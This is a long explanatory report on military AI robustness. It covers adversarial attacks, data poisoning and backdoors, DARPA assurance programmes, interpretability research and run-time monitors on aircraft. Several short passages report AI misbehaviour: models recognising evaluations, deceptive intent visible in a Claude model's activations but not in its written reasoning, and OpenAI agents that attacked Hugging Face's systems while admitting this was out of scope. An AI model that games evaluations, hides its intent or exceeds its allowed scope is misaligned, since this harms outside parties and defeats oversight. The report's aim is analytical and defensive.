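In the field, an enemy rarely controls every pixel of an image and will often use cruder means, such as decoys that make a system report something that isn't there or camouflage that makes it miss something that is. DARPA once had a squad of Marines walk around in front of a person-detection system for six days to supply it with training data. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach it undetected. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts that some succeeded by hiding in a cardboard box or dressing up as trees. They didn't need to know the system's weights, because the training data showed people walking and a moving box looks very different.

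An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it, by corrupting its training data. Such poisoning may make the model worse in general or plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. A backdoor is especially hard to find by testing, because testers who don't know the trigger will see good results.

How much of this would work in a war is uncertain. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly shown such attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the system's inner workings. Dust, distance and a moving camera may ruin a carefully designed pattern, but they interfere less with a simple disguise such as a cardboard box.

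### GARD and defences against deception

DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Most defences at the time worked only against the particular attack they were designed to stop. GARD's researchers set out to develop a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, and to build defences against broad categories of attack.

GARD researchers tested defences on a virtual test bed called Armory. A researcher using Armory runs a defence against known attacks in a realistic scenario, then changes the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and that the programme developed further. The library covers altered inputs, poisoned data, and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data by querying it.

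GARD's researchers, who came from Google, IBM, the University of Chicago and elsewhere, also released a set of images for studying printed patches that confuse object detectors, according to DARPA's *GARD*. They also produced "test dummies", sample defences on which other researchers could practise. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and planned to wind the programme down in fiscal 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. DARPA's Matt Turek called the defences state of the art and said in ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) that the Pentagon could adapt the tools to its own needs.

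Much of GARD's output consists of tools for measuring how well defences work. These are useful because a researcher can easily design a defence that beats a weak attack and stop there. But a defence that passes in Armory has only survived known attacks, so these tools don't provide the guarantee in the programme's name.

### SABER and attacks on whole systems

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), shifted the focus from the AI model to the vehicle or drone around it. SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. The risks to these systems in operation "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier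 work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy might manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. SABER's team combines physical tricks with cyber attacks and electronic warfare.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, laid out two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team's score is

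*R* = 1 / (*θP* × *P* + *θT* × *T* + *θC* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. If a vehicle that averages 20 km/h slows to 10 under attack, *P* is 0.5. With *T* at 0.4, *C* at 0.6 and equal weights, *R* is 2. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the later ones aim to raise *R* by 10, 20 and 40 per cent.

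A higher *R* means a better red team, but it does not measure whether the vehicle has become harder to attack. The team in the example could also reach the 40 per cent goal by cutting *T* to 0.2 and *C* to 0.37, without slowing the vehicle any further. The speed under attack is therefore more informative about a system's robustness than the combined score.

SABER is still under way. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results from the exercises appear to be public, so the programme's main product so far is a method. SABER covers only systems that classify what they sense, and leaves out language models. Bastian complained in 2025 that the department had no testing ground for such attacks. In its memorandum, the White House has since asked officials to plan an AI test range, if Congress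 funds it.

### People and older sensors make these mistakes too

Armies fooled human observers with dummy tanks long before neural networks existed, and older machines have failed too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both men in the jet. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a British inquiry found several causes, including how the Patriot classified targets and the jet's failure to broadcast an identification signal.

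It would be unreasonable to reject a detector merely because someone can deceive it. The analysts in the Maven comparison were wrong 16 per cent of the time, and software sometimes detects what they miss. Kraus recounts that during an early raid a Maven model detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had spotted, although more than half of its detections at the time were wrong. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike; when Maven was later tested on the same video, it took less than one second. A disguise that fools the software may not fool a person, and vice versa, which is a good reason to use both.

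The objection is weaker when thousands of units run the same model. If a decoy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each of ten analysts, independently, it will fool all ten only about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). Under the same conditions, though, it will fool either every identical copy of a detector or none. An enemy who can find out in advance which decoys fool the detector will deploy only those.

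An enemy who captured a drone could test disguises against it in private. If each new disguise had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an enemy who tried 230 of them would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.90). Testers need the same number of trials to show 99 per cent reliability, but the enemy needs only one failure and can then use the successful disguise everywhere.

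In practice, identical copies of a model never receive quite the same input, because distance, light and angle vary. A disguise that fools a camera also may not fool a laser scanner, so DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells the red team to consider several sensors at once. Identical copies also help in defence, because once engineers have retrained a model against a disguise, they can send the new version to every unit with a working data link, much faster than thousands of soldiers could be retrained. But somebody has to notice the disguise first, and the detector gives no warning when it misses a launcher.

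Keeping the model secret may protect it less than expected, because attacks now require less knowledge of their target than they used to. SABER's organisers plan to give the red team different amounts of information about each system, which should show how much protection secrecy provides.

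## Opacity and DARPA's attempt to make AI explain itself

If engineers could see why a detector gives the scores it does, they could anticipate many of its failures and fix them before an enemy found them. When a system is opaque, they can observe its outputs but can't tell the reasons for them just by inspecting its parts. Secrecy, complexity and learned reasoning can each make a system opaque, and explanations help with some of these more than others.

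A system can be opaque because its vendor refuses to show the code or because an agency has classified the training data. The remedy is access, for example through a contract that lets government testers examine the software. A vendor's explanation is a poor substitute because outsiders can't check it.

A system can also be too complicated for its user even though someone else understands it. An operator who sees the Maven Smart System recommend one aircraft over another may not know how the software weighed flight time against the weapons on board. Explanations work well if programmers wrote that rule, because one of them can describe it and anyone who doubts the description can check it against the code.

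When a system learns its reasoning, as the truck-finder did, even its builders do not know what that reasoning is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn this, and that they are right to be concerned. Researchers have to infer the reasoning from experiments, so any explanation they give is a hypothesis and may be wrong.

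Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* objects that how language models work is well known, and that "black box" refers only to the immense scale and complexity of the weights. The arithmetic is well known, but the article grants that how a model infers particular correlations from its training data remains opaque. An officer deciding whether to believe a detection needs to know about those correlations.

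### The Explainable AI programme

DARPA started its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in May 2017 and planned it to last four years. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave. Eleven teams developed techniques. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

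The programme assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A decision tree sorts objects by a series of questions, such as whether the object has wheels and whether it is longer than four metres. Anyone can follow the questions, but decision trees tend to be less accurate than deep neural networks, which nobody can follow. DARPA graphed accuracy against explainability and labelled the graph "notional", so its points were not measurements. The teams were supposed to find techniques that were easier to explain and about as accurate.

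One of the programme's results suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is not strict. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek's July 2021 slides summarising the programme he then managed, describes a technique from Berkeley called Guided Zoom. It finds the part of an image that counted most towards the classifier's answer and compares it with the evidence for that category in the training images. If the two don't match, the system can change its answer. This raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on images of aircraft and from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds. The gains are small and the underlying network is as opaque as before, but a method developed for explanation made the system more accurate.

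The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of video and other material, and must reject the false alarms. The software might label a clip as two trucks being loaded and show what in the clip led to that label, and the analyst would then decide whether to report it. In autonomy, an operator sends a drone or vehicle on a series of missions, mostly simulated in this programme. After each mission, the system explains what it did, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

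### How the techniques work

DARPA sorted the techniques into three strategies. Model induction treats the network as a sealed box and experiments on it. Suppose the truck-finder gives a picture of a truck on a dirt road a score of 0.93. A program hides parts of the picture, runs each altered version through the network and records the score:

| Visible in the picture | Score for "truck" |
|---|---|
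| Truck and road | 0.93 |
| Road only | 0.78 |
| Truck only | 0.38 |
| Neither | 0.23 |

The program then fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ 0.23 + 0.15 × *truck* + 0.55 × *road*

where *truck* and *road* are 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it isn't. In this picture the road contributes more than three times as much as the truck, which no printout of the weights would have revealed. Real programs divide the picture into dozens of regions and test hundreds of combinations, and the formula fits less neatly. It also holds only for this picture and others very like it.

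Interpretable models are built from the start so that people can read them. A grammar for images, for instance, might describe a truck as a cab, a bed and wheels in a certain arrangement. The system has to find these parts before it can report a truck, and the list of parts serves as the explanation. If the system has mistaken a water tank for a cab, the analyst can see that.

DARPA's "deep explanation" approach changes the neural network or adds to it. Engineers can train a second network, much like one that writes captions, to produce sentences such as "it has fur, whiskers and claws" for the label "cat". Gunning and Aha note that such a network could generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features the original network used. This is a serious weakness because the second network learns what people typically write about cats, so it could mention whiskers even if the first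 network based its score on a sofa in the image.

A team led by the company Charles River Analytics tried to avoid this by testing what caused the network's output. It searched the network's internal numbers for traces of concepts that a user would recognise, then systematically added or removed each concept and recorded how the output changed. It used the results to model which concepts affected the output, and turned the model into a short narrative for the user.

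### What the user studies found

The teams tested their explanations on people, and most of these experiments compared users who saw explanations with users who didn't. DARPA's framework also called for a group with partial explanations and one with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. Its measures included how clear and useful people found the explanations, whether they could predict what the system would do, whether they did their task better, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Finding and correcting the system's errors counted as "extra credit".

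About 12,700 people took part, according to Turek. Some 10,800 worked through the experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Such numbers are unusual in this field, where many methods are never tested on users, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*. But people doing small paid tasks online are not intelligence analysts, and Turek's summary omits the sizes of most of the effects.

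Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to add something. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could also make performance worse, because interpreting them takes mental effort. Users trusted a system much more when they could also give it advice, such as written rules for a self-driving car, than when it only explained its decisions.

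These findings conflict in practice. Explanations help most when the system is wrong, but users don't know in advance when that is, so they have to read every explanation. The launcher detector in the earlier example raised 590 alarms. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on the explanation for each would need almost five hours.

A user can also understand a system without getting the right answer. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, by showing similar cases the algorithm had learned from. In a study, radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Predicting the algorithm's answer can help someone decide when to overrule it, but doesn't by itself improve the diagnosis.

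The type of explanation matters too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested six types, and a version with no explanation, on 286 people. Counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the answer ("without the wheels, this would have been a shed"), did well. Confidence scores did less well, though they are the easiest to show an operator.

Some of the programme's clearest gains went to engineers, although DARPA had set it up mainly for analysts and operators. Guided Zoom was one example. Another was a Carnegie Mellon University tool that helped people find backdoors in poisoned image classifiers. As of September 2020, a person using it did better than existing automated systems did alone. The work also showed that someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model, because an attack doesn't require the exact trigger. Explanations may have served engineers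 better partly because engineers have hours to study a single classifier.

### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

XAI ended before ChatGPT appeared, and its methods suited systems that choose from a list of labels or actions. In July 2025 the White House (2025) returned to the problem in *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes the inner workings of frontier models as "poorly understood". According to the plan, technologists know in general how language models work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes the models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (the study of how AI systems produce their outputs), control and robustness. It also called for the military to adopt AI aggressively, without making adoption conditional on this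 research.

DARPA's answer is AI Forge, which it runs jointly with the National Science Foundation and in collaboration with the government's centre for AI standards. In January 2026 the organisers met eight frontier AI companies and AI officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies to agree on the research problems, which they published in June. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, but the military needs to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. It adds that today's methods don't scale, and that automating them might help but could also produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

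XAI's techniques mostly explained one decision at a time. For AI agents, DARPA now wants methods that explain a whole sequence of actions, including the agent's plans and its use of tools and memory. It also wants ways to trace failures that appear only after many steps, and to do so without access to the model's internals.

The programme is at an early stage. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the site where universities apply, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Each project is to last 12 months, with a first-round budget limit of $1.5 million, excluding computing. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes a second round, for which the organisers cut the interpretability problems from five to two: predicting failures early enough to act, and establishing what caused them. DARPA promises the universities access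 to frontier models. The research depends heavily on whether the companies that make the models let the universities see the numbers inside them as well as the text they produce.

### What researchers can see inside a frontier model

Most of the progress since XAI has come from AI companies. Every frontier lab now has a team that tries to work out what its models are doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These teams study activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because the model represents many more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them.

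A common tool for separating the concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. It rewrites a list of activations *a* as a sum of fixed patterns *d*, each multiplied by a strength *f*:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training penalises the autoencoder for reproducing *a* inaccurately and for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers then collect the passages where, say, pattern 3 is strongest. If the passages are all about bridges, the researchers label the pattern "bridges". To test the label, they raise or lower *f*₃ while the model is running and check whether it writes more or less about bridges. If it does, they have evidence that the pattern affects what the model writes, which the matching passages alone can't provide.

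In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its method for tracing a model's computation captured only a fraction of it, even on short, simple prompts. An intelligence report is much longer and can run to thousands of words. Anthropic also acknowledged that some of what the method showed might be an artefact of the tools, and that people needed hours to work through the results.

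Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns a model's activations into readable text, so researchers don't have to label patterns one by one. The text can include signs that a model has recognised a test. According to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the decoded text indicated that Claude was treating a standard set of programming problems as an evaluation 26 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in ordinary use. Dubach adds that the decoded text can contain false claims and varies with the layer examined. The method is also expensive and works on only one layer at a time, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*.

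Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading that would take much less work. But innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The Decoder reports cases in which signs that a Claude model intended to deceive a suspected evaluator appeared in its activations but not in its written reasoning. A written admission, however, is strong evidence of a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators found that one agent had written that this was outside the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

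Interpretability researchers can sometimes show that a particular concept or mechanism affected a model's answer, but they can't yet show that a frontier model contains no dangerous mechanism, because their tools leave most of the computation unexplained. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its models, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

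### The argument from opacity

"We cannot field opaque systems in situations where lives are at stake," an unnamed senior defence official told the Defense Innovation Board, according to Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance*. American forces had been fielding such systems for years, so this can only be a claim about what they ought to do. Spelled out, the argument runs:

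1. Lethal and intelligence decisions can kill people or mislead a government, so anyone who relies on a system for them needs good grounds to expect that it is right in the case at hand.
2. Only people who know why a system produces its outputs can have such grounds.
3. Nobody knows this about large neural networks.
4. So nobody should rely on large neural networks for these decisions.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The third is broadly true for now, though interpretability research is slowly making it less true. Most of the disagreement is about the second.

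The case for explainable AI is that tests cover only the situations testers thought of. If every truck in the test images is on a dirt road, a truck detector that relies mostly on the road will pass. Someone who knows about this reliance can predict that the detector will miss trucks parked in a field, before anyone has a picture of one.

Defenders of opaque systems reply that tested performance is enough. Doctors saw that aspirin worked and prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how. This is a good reply where trials are plentiful and conditions stay the same, as they may for a program that reads serial numbers on crates. It is much weaker in war, where an enemy changes the conditions on purpose and some of the most important events are too rare to test. A language model may also act differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated. Suppliers keep updating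 their models too, and *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes a proof that a model can pass every safety test and still become severely misaligned after a single, apparently harmless training update.

Human judgement is opaque too. Nobody can inspect an analyst's neurons, and people often give confident but mistaken accounts of why they chose something. The second premise is therefore too strong, because it would mean that no commander could rely on an analyst either. But people have much more experience of how other people go wrong than of how neural networks do. A commander can question a language model as well as an analyst, but the model's account of itself may have little to do with what happened inside it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which altered the internal computations of eight small models and tested whether they could report the changes, treats such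 reports as behaviour, not as proof that a model has access to its own workings. Its results were negative, although larger models may differ.

A weaker form of the second premise is more defensible: the higher the stakes and the less the tests resemble real conditions, the more people need evidence besides the tests. Such evidence includes knowledge of how the system works and mathematical guarantees about what it will never do.

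Explanations can also make matters worse. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran a simplified version of the task of matching academic papers with reviewers, and highlighted text that popular explanation methods had picked out as relevant. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reports that the highlights made participants more confident but their decisions worse. An operator who already tends to accept the machine's output may find a plausible reason more persuasive than a score alone. So a vendor can't meet the demand for inspection just by displaying reasons on the screen, though the finding doesn't make opaque systems any safer to rely on.

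An explanation deserves some weight once people have used it to correctly predict how the system will behave on new inputs. This is easy to check for the truck-finder, because testers can park a few trucks in a field and fly a drone over them. Researchers can so far explain only fragments of the computation behind an assessment written by a frontier model, so most of the text has no explanation to check.

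## Guaranteed limits on systems that learn

Engineers who can't explain a system can still limit what it does. They might let a learned controller fly an aircraft freely, but add a separate device that prevents the aircraft from going below a set altitude. They then have to trust the device, which is far simpler than the controller.

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest limits. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than once in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). By the formula for failure-free trials, showing that a system meets this standard at 90 per cent confidence would take 2.3 billion hours, or about 260,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Engineers therefore need an argument that also covers situations no aircraft has flown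 in.

### What a guarantee can cover

Some proofs are about the network itself. Suppose one unit of a network takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, computes 2*x* − *y* and turns negative results into zero. Its output must be between 0 and 2. Verification programs trace such ranges through every layer. If the final range excludes a dangerous output, this proves that no input in the starting range can cause it. The work grows quickly with the number of units. Each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good programs rule out most of these without checking them one by one.

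The standard test case is a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites several studies of them. These networks take inputs such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write a rule like "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, never advise flying on". The truck-finder's inputs are pixels, and nobody can specify which combinations of pixels show a truck. Hobbs and colleagues note that complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees even for controllers with simpler inputs.

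Engineers can instead prove something about the envelope, the limits that a surrounding mechanism enforces. The proof holds however badly the network behaves, as long as the mechanism works and its model of the aircraft is accurate enough.

A statistical guarantee gives a probability, as with the 230 failure-free trials that show 99 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. It can cover anything a person can mark as right or wrong, including the truck-finder's answers, but it allows some failures and may not hold when conditions change.

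### How a run-time monitor works

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A system called Auto GCAS, which the Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, predicted that the jet would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

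Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, but the same design can supervise a neural network. Engineers call one version of it the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "push the nose down".
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed and predicts where the command would take it by the next check.
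3. The monitor works out whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over.
5. When the aircraft is clear of the limit, the learned controller gets control back.

The backup may only be able to level the wings and pull up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup must be simple enough to verify but doesn't have to match what the learned controller can do.

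The proof starts from a state in which the backup can save the aircraft. The monitor allows a command only if the backup could still save the aircraft afterwards. If a command fails that check, the monitor uses the backup, which the previous check showed would work. The backup can therefore always save the aircraft, whatever the learned controller commands. When a supplier updates the network, engineers don't have to repeat the proof, though they would have to repeat many of the tests.

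### An aircraft with a minimum altitude

An aircraft can be above its minimum altitude and already certain to break it. Suppose the floor is 18,700 feet and the aircraft is descending at *v* = 400 feet per second. The backup takes *t* = 0.5 seconds to respond, then accelerates the aircraft upwards at *a* = 64 feet per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. Before the descent stops, the aircraft loses

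*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 200 + 1,250 = 1,450 feet

The monitor must therefore hand over control by 20,150 feet. A handover at 19,500 feet, still 800 feet above the floor, would let the aircraft sink to 18,050. In a gentler descent of 100 feet per second, it would lose only about 128 feet, so the learned controller could keep control down to about 18,830. A handover at a fixed altitude would come too late in a dive or needlessly early in a gentle descent.

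The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these numbers. If a heavy load cuts the upward acceleration to 48 feet per second squared, the aircraft loses 1,867 feet and sinks 417 feet below the floor, even though the proof is correct. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst plausible values. If they also assume that the altimeter may read 300 feet too high, the monitor has to step in at 20,867 feet, which leaves the learned controller a smaller range of altitudes.

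The floor in this example comes from a real test. In September 2024, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, recount, a monitor called Guardrails flew on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. Guardrails blends commands instead of switching abruptly:

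command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit. If the pilot commands 0 g, the backup commands 2 g, and λ is 0.75, the aircraft receives a command of 1.5 g.

The jet stayed within its altitude and airspace limits but exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed when the pilot kept trying to fly below the minimum altitude. These flights did not test Guardrails on an AI pilot, but *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations of the X-62A in which a related monitor supervised a neural network.

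### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Neural networks had flown the real X-62A before then, in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE). DARPA set up ACE to develop air-combat AI that pilots would trust, and prepared for it with a competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams built agents to fight one-on-one in a simulator. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the contest, supplied practice opponents. It trained the best of them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. This agent fought earlier versions of itself, and whenever it won often enough, a copy of it joined the pool of opponents.

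In the final in August 2020, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset by five fights to none. According to DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the pilot could not counter the agent's very accurate gun attacks, which often came just as the two aircraft met. But the simulator gave the agents "perfect state information", so they knew exactly where the opponent was and how it was moving. Defense News (2024) points out that they also hadn't yet learned the safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet.

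DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that ACE put learned agents on the X-62A in December 2022. By September 2023 they had made 21 test flights, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. For two weeks that month, the jet fought mock battles against an F-16 flown by a human. It began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

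Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit to monitor it and switch between agents. They could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI won. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. The flights continued in 2024, and on 2 May the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the jet while AI flew it.

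The flights showed that learned agents can fly a real fighter fast and close to another aircraft, with pilots ready to take over. They are much weaker evidence of reliability. Even 21 flights without a takeover would show only about 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, and only if the same software had flown every time. The team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average and tried several agents, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system. Kohler's official account says the flights proved that such AI can be used safely in aerospace, which is fair if it means in a supervised test.

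The dogfights also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A tests lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air-to-air combat. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), addresses some of these gaps by studying combat between several aircraft when the agents see only part of what is happening and conditions drift away from those in training.

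The Air Force wants to apply lessons from ACE to its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It has planned for more than a thousand. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. These jets have no pilot on board to disengage the software. Someone on the ground or in another aircraft might be able to, but an enemy will try to jam the link. A mechanism on the aircraft therefore has to do at least some of the safety pilots' job, and a run-time monitor is an obvious candidate.

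### DARPA's search for broader guarantees

A monitor's proof may no longer hold if the aircraft or its surroundings change. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, under way by 2020, studied how to keep guarantees up to date for vehicles with learned components. According to DARPA, older methods assume that a system stops learning once it is in use. The programme's goal was "continual assurance", which SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* describes as a provisional guarantee made at the design stage that engineers keep checking and updating during operation.

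One team, which included Collins Aerospace and Stanford, used formal contracts between components, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. The contract for a camera system might guarantee that it locates a vehicle to within two metres in clear weather, and the contract for the steering might guarantee that the vehicle stays on the road if the location is that accurate. Together these guarantees imply that the vehicle stays on the road in clear weather, and a monitor can check for fog. ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program* reports signs of progress after a first phase of 18 months. The programme was meant to produce public design tools, so the engineers of each vehicle still have to make their own case for its safety.

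Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) tries to change the AI system itself by combining learning with explicit rules. DARPA (2022) argued that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, while systems that reason with explicit rules can offer assurance but handle real-world uncertainty badly. In a hybrid, a network might label the buildings in a drone's view while written rules determine where the drone may fly. DARPA announced the teams in September 2023, and Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects* reports four teams in a three-phase programme. DARPA's page on *ANSR* still says the programme is seeking hybrid algorithms.

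AI Quantified (AIQ) deals with generative models, which have no equivalent of an altitude floor. Its researchers are testing whether they can use mathematics and better measurement to guarantee when a model will or won't show a capability. DARPA's *AIQ* criticises current evaluation for giving AI systems quizzes like those for people, although a model may answer differently if someone merely rewords the question. One contractor, Kitware, is building tests that generate new questions, including deliberately difficult ones. After a year, the programme's manager still described evaluation as offering "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment" (Shafto, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*). He said he would highlight promising approaches, which falls far short of guaranteeing how a deployed model will perform.

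The newest programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), aims to attach a proof to each answer. DARPA's *CLARA* criticises the usual practice of adding a reasoning program to a language model, and calls for logic to be built into the learning itself. In one existing example of this, a network reads handwritten digits and written rules add them up. Training uses errors in the sum to correct the network.

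Reasoning about uncertain statements quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. Six hundred statements, each true or false, have 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations. If they fall into 60 independent groups of ten, a program needs to track only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, combinations (Grosof, 2026, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*). The CLARA programme requires systems whose answers a computer can fully verify, with error rates no worse than those of the best existing systems.

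CLARA is a small and very new programme. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) caps awards at $2 million per proposer over two years. DARPA (2026) expected the work to start on 22 June, though it doesn't appear to have announced the winners. On that schedule, the first phase would end around September 2027.

### Rules that nobody can write down

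Proofs like CLARA's show that a conclusion follows from its premises. If the network misreads the 3 in 3 + 5 as an 8, the rules will still produce a valid proof that the answer is 13.

Grosof's military example is a rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus. Engineers could require every strike to be at least 200 metres from every bus on a list, and prove that the software never breaks this rule. But the list would come from a detector. If the detector missed 5 buses in 100, the software could approve strikes next to those five without breaking the rule. The protection for actual buses would therefore be statistical, and would depend on how well the detector worked in that place and weather. An altitude floor also depends on a sensor, but an altimeter measures altitude fairly directly, and engineers can put a limit on its error.

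"Strike only lawful targets" is much harder to specify because people can agree more easily on what a school bus is than on what makes a target lawful. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. There is no way to measure "excessive", and two careful officers may disagree about the same strike. Programmers could replace the word with a maximum number of expected civilian deaths and prove that the software respects it, but a strike below that number could still be unlawful if the military advantage was trivial.

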